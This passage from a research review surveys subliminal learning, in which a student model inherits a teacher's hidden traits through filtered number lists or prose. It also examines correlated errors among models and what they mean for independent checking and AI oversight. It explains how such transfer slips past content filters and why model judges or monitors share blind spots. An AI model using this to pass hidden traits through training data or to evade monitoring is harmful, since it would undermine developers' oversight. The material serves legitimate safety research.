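Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation that applies when teacher and student start with identical weights. Suppose that acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. On some prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\Delta = \eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

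$$\delta^\top \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never goes against the teacher's change. It goes partly in the same direction whenever the trait has altered the teacher's outputs on that prompt, even if the prompt has nothing to do with the trait. If the student starts from different weights, however, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and a step that reduces the difference may not bring the student closer to the trait.

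As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, the guarantee covers only the student's first step, not the thousands that follow. It also assumes that the trait changed the teacher's weights, so it doesn't apply to a trait that comes from a system prompt.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether a student's pull towards its teacher lasts over many training steps. It uses a tiny network that classifies handwritten digits and has three extra outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly on average, where guessing would get about 10 per cent. On 78 per cent of training steps, the student's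 update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When the researchers removed that slight component from each update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, so a very weak pull repeated over many steps was enough to teach the student to recognise digits.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give a more concrete account of how teachers pass on a trait they get from a prompt. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. Blank and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations with a cat-loving prompt and with a neutral one. When they added this vector to a model with no cat prompt and had it write numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired the preference. When they kept the prompt but removed the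 vector, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Fine-tuning had given the student a similar vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the preference.

This would explain why a trait rarely passes between unrelated models, since the same direction in two models' activations can mean different things. Steering Qwen with its own vectors made Qwen's number lists easier to predict, but steering OLMo with OLMo's vectors for the same traits made Qwen's lists harder to predict. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports the idea that the link between numbers and cats arose by chance in a particular set of weights. Adding the same random noise to the teacher's and the student's weights, which creates more of these chance links, made the transfer stronger.

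A single vector probably can't account for everything a student inherits from its teacher. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly on the letter-counting task, and it reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.8 per cent for their best student. On counts higher than any in its training, the vector got nothing right, while the student got 11.1 per cent right.

### How robust the effect is

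Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the whole effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular shortcut for fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions it can use. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. If they were right, subliminal learning would matter little to developers who train the full model.

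Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion depended on the settings. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for every rank. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. The student that named the cat 87 per cent of the time was trained at rank 1, while a student fully fine-tuned on the same lists named it 3 per cent of the time. But with 500,000 distinct lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia too, so the artefact claim is wrong as stated.

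A large commercial dataset therefore doesn't by itself protect a student from inheriting its teacher's leanings. Olmo 3's 2.3 million reasoning examples far exceed 500,000. However, they came from more than one teacher, and presumably no one had instructed those teachers to fixate on a subject such as cats. An ordinary teacher's leanings are probably much weaker than the ones in these experiments.

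Nief and colleagues' other finding, that a student's preference can depend on its system prompt, is harder to dismiss. One student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given that prompt. With an empty system prompt, it named the wolf in 12.9 per cent, not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent. Commercial products typically run with different system prompts, so a preference that mostly disappears when the prompt changes is a weak link between two of them.

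A student may keep a trace of a trait that its answers no longer show. Vo and colleagues trained chains of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model and learned only from number lists written by the model before it. The owl-loving teachers mentioned owls in every answer, while the first students did so in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. Without the system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their activations still leaned in the teachers' direction on every question. The rates of owl mentions may overstate how well traits survive in general, because the researchers chose two of the three starting teachers based on how many of their replies passed the filter.

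A student often inherits only an approximation of its teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much the probability of each of 30 possible answers rose in students whose teachers had different favourite colours, animals or cities. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A researcher who looks only for the teacher's exact trait will therefore miss some of what the student inherits.

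A student can also pick up a subject without the attitude towards it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from one that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42 per cent of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39 per cent, against 8 per cent for the original model. Attitude did make a difference with the colour crimson, which students of the crimson-loving teacher named as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers and students of the crimson-hating teacher in only 3 per cent. When expressing values, two students might therefore raise the same subject unusually often without taking the same side.

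A filter that looks for mentions of cats can't catch this, but information about the teacher can be recovered from the numbers. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that would make a given set of number lists most probable. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompt they recovered named the teacher's favourite animal. They sometimes recovered the animal even when ordinary fine-tuning had not passed the trait on to the student. In such cases, changing the training method could make the student pick it up, so one failed transfer is poor evidence that a dataset is free of the trait.

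### What can pass between developers

A student may benefit less from a teacher's text when the teacher comes from another model family. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on text that several models had written without any prompt. The small model's own text helped it most, followed by text from a larger Qwen2.5 model. Text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with a different training recipe, helped less, and text from a Llama model often did harm. A Llama student gained no more from Qwen's text than from its own, so Qwen's text wasn't simply better. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that such training mostly brings out abilities the student already has.

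A related teacher has less of an advantage when the training data consists of ordinary requests and answers. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) compared teachers for training models in several languages, scoring each on a combination of the quality of its data and its student's results. A teacher from the student's own family ranked first or second for three of the four base models. But Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked in the top three for all four, so developers with unrelated base models still have reason to choose the same teacher.

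Hidden traits are much less likely to pass between model families. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on the filtered answers of their letter-counting Qwen teacher, and it scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for its control. Training Nemotron directly on counting examples raised its accuracy to 80.9 per cent, which shows that it could learn the task.

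Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by training thousands of students with different settings. They counted how many assigned a higher probability to the teacher's animal than any control student did.

| Teacher and student, trained on number lists | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
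| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the small figures reflect more than chance. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 runs beat every control, when chance would rarely have produced more than 229. Transfer therefore doesn't require identical initial weights, though it is weak without them. Tang and colleagues saw their strongest transfer between different Pythia models after long training, but that training also made the students worse at predicting text, which a commercial developer would try to avoid.

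The effect can cross between model families, perhaps partly because some of the signal is simple. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number occurred. In Pythia, the new lists passed on 40 to 92 per cent as much of the preference as the originals did, but in OLMo only 5 to 36 per cent. A student from any family can learn that some numbers are more common than others, though what else changes as it does so will depend on its own weights.

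A preference passes between different models much more easily when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. When Tang and colleagues had the teacher score text that the student wrote, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. In 13 of the 30, the different model was a better teacher than one built from the student's own base. But the signal is less hidden than the text suggests, because the teacher's probabilities can favour the word "bear" at places where the text never uses it. When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison between a smaller Pythia teacher and a larger Pythia student, almost none of the preference passed on. In practice, this kind of training is mainly available to developers who use open-weight teachers.

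A teacher's traits can show in more ways in ordinary prose than in numbers. In experiments on what they call phantom transfer, Draganov and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a fondness for the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan and had them answer everyday instructions. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject and used a judge model, told what to look for, to flag even subtle signs of the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, including students from other model families. Later work found faint clues in the data, which human readers and judge models could often identify. Feng and colleagues report that Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, and another team attribute the transfer between families to these clues. If they are right, phantom transfer is an extreme case of transfer through visible content,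 in which the clues are too faint for a filter to remove but any language model can still learn from them.

Visible content and manner are therefore the main routes of inheritance between developers' models, since they require only that the student learns from text. Hidden transfer of the numerical kind has mostly needed a common base model, and copied weights are rare among the links that Adhikesaven and colleagues verified. Hidden transfer could still matter when developers do share a base. For example, two companies might each fine-tune the same Qwen base model on answers from a Qwen assistant built on that base. Even if each company removed every mention of Qwen and every opinion it objected to, their products might still lean the same way on subjects that appear nowhere in either company's data.

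## What it means for two models to be independent

Two companies that fine-tune the same Qwen model are independent as businesses. A user who compares their products' answers needs a different kind of independence, because the user cares whether both are likely to be wrong at once.

People who call two models "independent" can mean at least four things. They may mean that different companies built the models, or that the models were trained with no data, teacher or weights in common. They may instead mean that the models' errors are statistically independent, so the chance that both models are wrong is the product of each one's chance of being wrong. Or they may mean that the errors are independent given difficulty, which means that this rule holds among equally hard questions, even if it fails over the whole test.

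Two models from different companies may still tend to fail on the same questions or choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of them, or roughly 3,000 questions, and chose different wrong answers on only a handful of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Hard questions could explain why both models were wrong so often, but not why they almost always chose the same wrong answer.

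Different training histories don't guarantee independence either. Suppose one company trains only on newspapers and another only on forum posts, with no document or teacher in common. Both models will probably find long multiplications harder than short ones, so both will make more errors on the long ones. Their errors are then not statistically independent, though they may still be independent given difficulty. Now suppose journalists and forum users have both repeated some wrong birth dates for actors that film fans have long believed. Even among birth-date questions that are equally hard for models in general, these two models will tend to miss the same ones.

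Professional standards have used origins as a proxy for independence. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a widely used standard for checking software treats a checker as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. The checker and the developer can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. Ghanem instead treats independence as a property of a pair, since a checker may be independent of one model and not of another. The test divides the rate at which the checker misses the model's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 means the two are independent, and a higher ratio means they share blind spots.

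### The difficulty argument

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear reactors met this problem decades ago. One defence against programming mistakes is to have several teams write the same program separately and combine the programs' outputs by vote. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) reports that some developers maintained that such programs would obviously fail independently. Teams can work differently, write different code and even make different mistakes, but in use it matters only whether their programs fail on different occasions.

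Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate development isn't enough. Their argument carries over to language models with little change. Let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of question $x$, meaning the share of all the models that developers might have built which get it wrong. Building two models separately then amounts to drawing two at random from that population. On any one question, both are wrong with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Over the whole test, the probability is the average of that square:

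$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

$E$ is the average over questions, and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between questions. Multiplying the two error rates gives only the first term. The variance is never negative and is zero only if all questions are equally hard.

Suppose that two models each have an error rate of 1 per cent on half the questions in a test and 39 per cent on the other half, and that their errors are independent within each half. Each model is wrong on 20 per cent of the questions overall. Both are wrong on 0.01 per cent of the easy half and 15.21 per cent of the hard half, which averages 7.6 per cent, whereas multiplying their overall error rates would give 4 per cent. If one model gets a question wrong, there is a 97.5 per cent chance that the question is from the hard half, so the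 other model's chance of being wrong rises from 20 to 38 per cent, even though neither model influenced the other.

The problem remains even when error rates are low. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case in which the average program failed on only two inputs in 10,000, but a few inputs caused up to 10 per cent of programs to fail. A majority vote would need 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

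The model generously assumes that separate development makes errors independent given difficulty. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that advocates of the method might regard this as an unattainable ideal, and that even this ideal doesn't make errors independent overall. A shared teacher would be one reason for two models to fall short of it. If the two models in the example were both wrong on 12 per cent of questions instead of 7.6, difficulty would account for 3.6 points of the excess over 4 per cent, and the remaining 4.4 points would need another explanation.

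The argument also assumes that both models find the same questions hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and considered programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. If method A produces difficulties $\theta_A$ and method B produces $\theta_B$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

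The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same questions and negative if each does well where the other does badly. Suppose model A has error rates of 1 and 39 per cent on the two halves of the test, and model B has error rates of 39 and 1 per cent. Each is still wrong on 20 per cent of the questions overall, but both are wrong on only 0.39 per cent, about a tenth of the 4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

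Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warn that a different method can be so much worse that its difference doesn't help. Suppose model B is wrong on 60 per cent of the half of the questions that is easy for A, and on 45 per cent of the half that is hard for A. The covariance is negative, but A and B are both wrong on 9.1 per cent of questions, compared with 7.6 per cent for two models like A. Even when the methods are equally good, mixing them doesn't always improve a majority vote among three programs, and Littlewood and colleagues report that one can construct cases where it does harm.

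### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program, from the same specification, to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but not one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

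Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255. Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of the same cases, when chance would usually have produced no overlap.

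Some of the students made the same mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. So two programs can share a mistake that is hard to detect by comparing only their outputs.

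Difficulty is one explanation for the joint failures. Knight and Leveson offer another, that compilers and tests catch the mistakes unique to one program but miss the ones that programs share. Something similar could happen with language models if their developers all use the same benchmarks to look for errors.

The experiment covered a single task, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Voting still helped on average. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the average majority vote of three programs was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some trios did worse than some single programs. They also report that the correlation between difficulties that Littlewood and Miller calculated from Knight and Leveson's data was positive, so the hoped-for benefit of deliberately different methods remained theoretical.

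Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents, systems that let a language model write, run and correct code. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed all 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with a predicted 115. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same cases.

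Most of the failures came from one wrong method. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains them. The models may have picked up the method from shared training data or a shared teacher, but it may also be a shortcut anyone might take. The students of the 1980s, who had no language model as a teacher, also made common mistakes in the geometry.

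### Three measures of shared error

Researchers who compare language models usually want a single number for each pair, but three common measures can give quite different results. For example, two models might each answer 100 questions with four options and each get 90 right. Both are right on 85, both are wrong on 5, and exactly one is wrong on the other 10. On 4 of the 5 questions that both get wrong, they choose the same wrong option.

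Agreement when both are wrong is the simplest:

$$A = \frac{\text{questions with the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions both get wrong}} = \frac{4}{5} = 80\%.$$

Kim and colleagues use this measure and compare it with random guessing among the wrong options. Random guessing would give 33 per cent with four options, but only 12.7 per cent on another of their tests, where most questions have ten. Percentages from different tests therefore can't be compared without their baselines. The measure also leaves out how often the two models are wrong together, which is what someone relying on a second opinion most needs to know. It can also rest on very few questions, in this case five.

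Error consistency looks only at whether each answer is right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trace it to work by Geirhos and colleagues in 2020 that compared image classifiers with people. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$, independent models would match on a share

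$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2),$$

and error consistency is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

In the example, $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90$ and $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$, so $k = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44$. Subtracting $c_{\text{exp}}$ matters because accurate models match often even when they are independent. Two independent models that are 90 per cent accurate match on 82 per cent of questions, and two that are 50 per cent accurate match on 50 per cent. But error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. This is a serious limitation for majority voting, because two identical wrong answers can outvote a correct one, while two different wrong answers may split the vote.

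Goel and colleagues designed CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, to close that gap. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, where error consistency uses only the option it chose. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the two models' probabilities for option $o$, the observed agreement is

$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

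the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its probabilities. For questions with $m$ options, the agreement to expect by chance is

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The fraction at the end assumes that a mistaken model is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. CAPA then combines the two numbers as before:

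$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If each model puts all its probability on its chosen answer, the example gives an observed agreement of $0.85 + 0.04 = 0.89$ and a chance agreement of $0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813$. CAPA is therefore $0.077/0.187 = 0.41$.

Changing the example slightly shows how the measures come apart. Both models are still right on 90 of 100 questions in every row.

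| Shared errors | Agreement when both are wrong | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong on 5, same answer on 4 | 80% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Both wrong on 5, never the same answer | 0% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Both wrong on 1, same answer | 100% | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The pair in the last row would look identical if we measured only how often the models agree when both are wrong, but they are both wrong no more often than independent models would be.

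Using probabilities lets CAPA capture similarity that top choices can miss, but it also mixes similarity with confidence. Suppose one model gives two options 49 and 51 per cent and another gives them 51 and 49. The models are almost the same, but they disagree completely if only their top choices count. CAPA's observed agreement for that question is a more sensible 0.50. Now suppose a model gives 70 per cent to the right answer and 10 per cent to each of three wrong ones on every question, and is compared with an exact copy of itself. The observed and chance agreement are both 0.52, so the pair gets a CAPA of 0, the score for independent models. Users who want to measure only shared mistakes may do better to count each chosen answer as certain, which CAPA also allows.

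Error consistency and CAPA can also mislead when two models differ in ability. Suppose one model is 95 per cent accurate and another 75 per cent, and the weaker one repeats every mistake of the stronger, choosing the same wrong option each time. The weaker model is useless as a check on the stronger one because it never catches an error. But the pair's error consistency is only 0.27 and its CAPA 0.29, since the weaker model makes many other mistakes. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a weak model can supervise a strong one.

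### What should count as chance

All three measures compare two models with an imaginary pair that errs at random. Real questions differ in difficulty, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would usually score above zero. In the difficulty argument, both models get 1 per cent of the easier half of the test wrong and 39 per cent of the harder half. Their error consistency is 0.23, and their CAPA is 0.14 if they pick their wrong answers at random.

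Suppose that every question has one tempting wrong option, and that a mistaken model chooses it 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent. Two unrelated models that are both wrong will then agree 66 per cent of the time, rather than 33, which makes the 80 per cent agreement in the worked example much less striking. CAPA would fall only from 0.41 to 0.40, because independent models with 90 per cent accuracy are both wrong so rarely that their choice of wrong option hardly affects the overall agreement expected by chance.

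Difficulty has a larger effect on CAPA. Suppose the error rate is 37 per cent on a quarter of the questions and 1 per cent on the rest, so each model is still 90 per cent accurate. Unrelated models would then both be wrong on 3.4 per cent of questions, rather than 1 per cent. If the chance level accounted for both difficulty and the tempting options, CAPA would fall from 0.41 to 0.23, which means nearly half of the original value came from the questions and not from any connection between the models.

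Whether to correct for difficulty and temptation depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to trust a panel's vote shouldn't correct for them, because shared errors can make the vote wrong whatever their cause. Knight and Leveson took this view when they tested for independence, arguing that in operation it doesn't matter why programs fail on the same input. To find out whether a shared teacher made two models alike, a researcher should remove both effects by comparing the pair with unrelated models on the same questions.

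That comparison is hard to make because, as Littlewood and colleagues observe, estimating the difficulty of a single input requires many independently developed programs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, partly address this by analysing ordinary tests separately from tests of unusual cases, although difficulty can still vary within each group. The problem is worse for language models, because the available models may not include enough unrelated ones. If most of them learned from Qwen, a wrong answer they got from Qwen will look naturally tempting, and correcting for that will remove the effect the researcher is looking for. Answers from people could help, since a wrong answer that most models but few people choose is unlikely to be tempting in itself.

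Sometimes the models are right and the answer key is wrong. Suppose that in the worked example, two of the four identical answers marked wrong were actually correct. After the key is corrected, each model is right on 92 questions, with both right on 87 and both wrong on 3. Agreement when both are wrong falls from 80 to 67 per cent, error consistency from 0.44 to 0.32, and CAPA from 0.41 to 0.27.

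This distortion grows as models improve, because mistakes in the answer key make up a larger share of their remaining errors. If the key contained any mistakes, two perfect models built independently would score the maximum on all three measures, because both would be marked wrong on exactly those questions and would give the same answers to them. Checking by hand the questions where models agree with each other but not with the key, of which there are four in the example, would catch most such cases.

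A second look doesn't always show which answer is right. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the specification left open which of two methods to use for measuring an angle. The methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not under the task's rounding rule. Programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program, so they counted as failures in borderline cases.

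When a task has no answer key, researchers often use a person's judgement instead. Kim and colleagues had models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and measured how closely the differences matched between models. They acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. If the person was unusually harsh on one résumé, every model will seem too generous, and their supposed errors will be correlated even if the models have nothing in common.

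## How often different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues took their data from two public leaderboards that provide each model's answer to every question. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers mostly open-weight models, and Stanford's, called Helm, includes many closed ones. The researchers measured how often each pair of models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
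|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement from random guessing | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs that agree more than random guessing would | 100% | 97.5% |
| Difference if both come from the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Difference if both have the same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
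| Difference if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates how agreement changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than the company. The best models from two different companies will probably share more wrong answers than most pairs do. The regression accounts for 61 per cent of the variation between pairs on Helm and 34 per cent on Hugging Face. It doesn't include data on teachers, so it can't show whether learning from the same teachers is why accurate models agree.

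When both were wrong, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time. The rate was lower, at 97 per cent, for two of Meta's Llama models, even though one is apparently an extension of the other that can also read images. Copied weights seem a more likely explanation for the Google and Writer models' agreement than a shared teacher, because a student that imitates text would be unlikely to reproduce thousands of mistakes so exactly.

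A weak model that can't answer a multiple-choice question may favour a particular letter, and two models that both favour A will share many wrong answers. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same questions with the options rotated. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors followed the option letter rather than the question, and it depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The Hugging Face leaderboard includes many small models, so letter preferences may account for part of the 42 per cent. They are a less plausible explanation for agreement among the most accurate models on Helm, which have less need to guess.

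The résumé task, in which 20 models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, is closer to ordinary use. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that ranked applicants with these models and each interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, so shared error explains only part of the difference.

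### Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

The accuracy result in the table closely resembles one from Goel and colleagues. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they used CAPA, their chance-corrected measure of similarity, to compare models from different developers. More accurate models had more similar errors, both on academic questions and on a set of reasoning puzzles. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained as assistants than among base models. Comparing only models from different developers excludes similarity within a model family, but not similarity that comes from two developers using the same third company's model as a teacher.

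Such a rise could occur without any connection between the models, because the questions that stronger models still miss are mostly the harder ones. For example, two models that each miss 1 per cent of the easier half of a test and 39 per cent of the harder half would have a CAPA of 0.14, even if neither influenced the other. Two weaker models that each miss 50 per cent of the easier half and 70 per cent of the harder half would have a CAPA of only 0.02. The stronger pair scores higher because nearly all their mistakes fall in the same half of the test.

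Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explains the similarity by grouping questions according to how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. If difficulty explained all the similarity, models should look almost independent on equally hard questions, so this result counts against the simplest version of the explanation. However, the check averaged over models of all abilities, so it doesn't show whether similarity still rises with capability among equally hard questions.

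In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for question difficulty when comparing models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts how likely the model is to answer correctly. They subtracted these predictions from the results of 72 models on Helm and 451 on Hugging Face, and looked for correlations in what was left. Most of the correlation that the earlier methods had found disappeared, and some strongly positive values became slightly negative.

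This doesn't mean that the models are independent. The difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so a mistake that most of them share can make a question look harder. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing only OpenAI's models on Helm. The correlations between those models fell to the level of noise, then grew again as the researchers added other companies' models. Models can therefore look independent because the analysis includes no others different enough to compare them with.

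For Helm, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were independent once difficulty was accounted for or too alike for the method to work. The results were clearer for the Hugging Face models, which were more varied. When the researchers allowed each model two kinds of ability instead of one, the models split into two clusters that matched neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects. The clusters seemed to reflect who had made the models and which families they came from. Difficulty therefore explains much of the overlap that simpler measures find, but some likeness among open-weight models remains. It is still unknown whether overlap would still rise with capability after the same correction.

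### Newer models and other tasks

The models on these leaderboards are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested recent models as judges on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers and is scored against an answer key. Frontier judges were more accurate than open-weight ones but shared more of their remaining errors. Errors correlated at 0.42 on average between frontier judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. Replacing one judge in a Gemini panel with another company's frontier model would therefore have added little independence.

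Between frontier and open-weight judges, the correlation was only 0.07. A difference in accuracy limits how high such a correlation can go, but if one judge is wrong on 10 per cent of the pairs and another on 30 per cent, their errors can still correlate at up to 0.51. The two groups therefore seem to make different mistakes. This fits the trend that Goel and colleagues reported, though the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

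Tests with fixed options limit how a model can be wrong. Fermi estimation, in which a model gives a rough figure for something like the number of piano tuners in a city, allows errors of any size in either direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of different small models on such questions correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the items as possible mistakes in the answer key, but removing them changed the average error that models shared on each question by only about 5 per cent, so the key is not the main cause of the correlation. The remaining explanations are similar training text and the questions themselves.

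At least one comparison found little overlap between the two best models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on a measure it calls fidelity deviation. Claude and Gemini scored best, but their deviations correlated at only 0.12, while several weaker models shared a pattern. This runs against the idea that the best models are the most alike. But the test had only 62 questions, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36.

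### Forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025. Spiro defined the error as the model's probability of a yes minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

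Since the models were released after many of the events, their training data may have included the answers. To check for this, Spiro flagged the 27 per cent of questions on which all three models were right and more than 95 per cent confident. With those questions removed, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the full set. The check would miss an answer that was in the training data of only one or two models, or one that did not raise all three models' confidence above 95 per cent.

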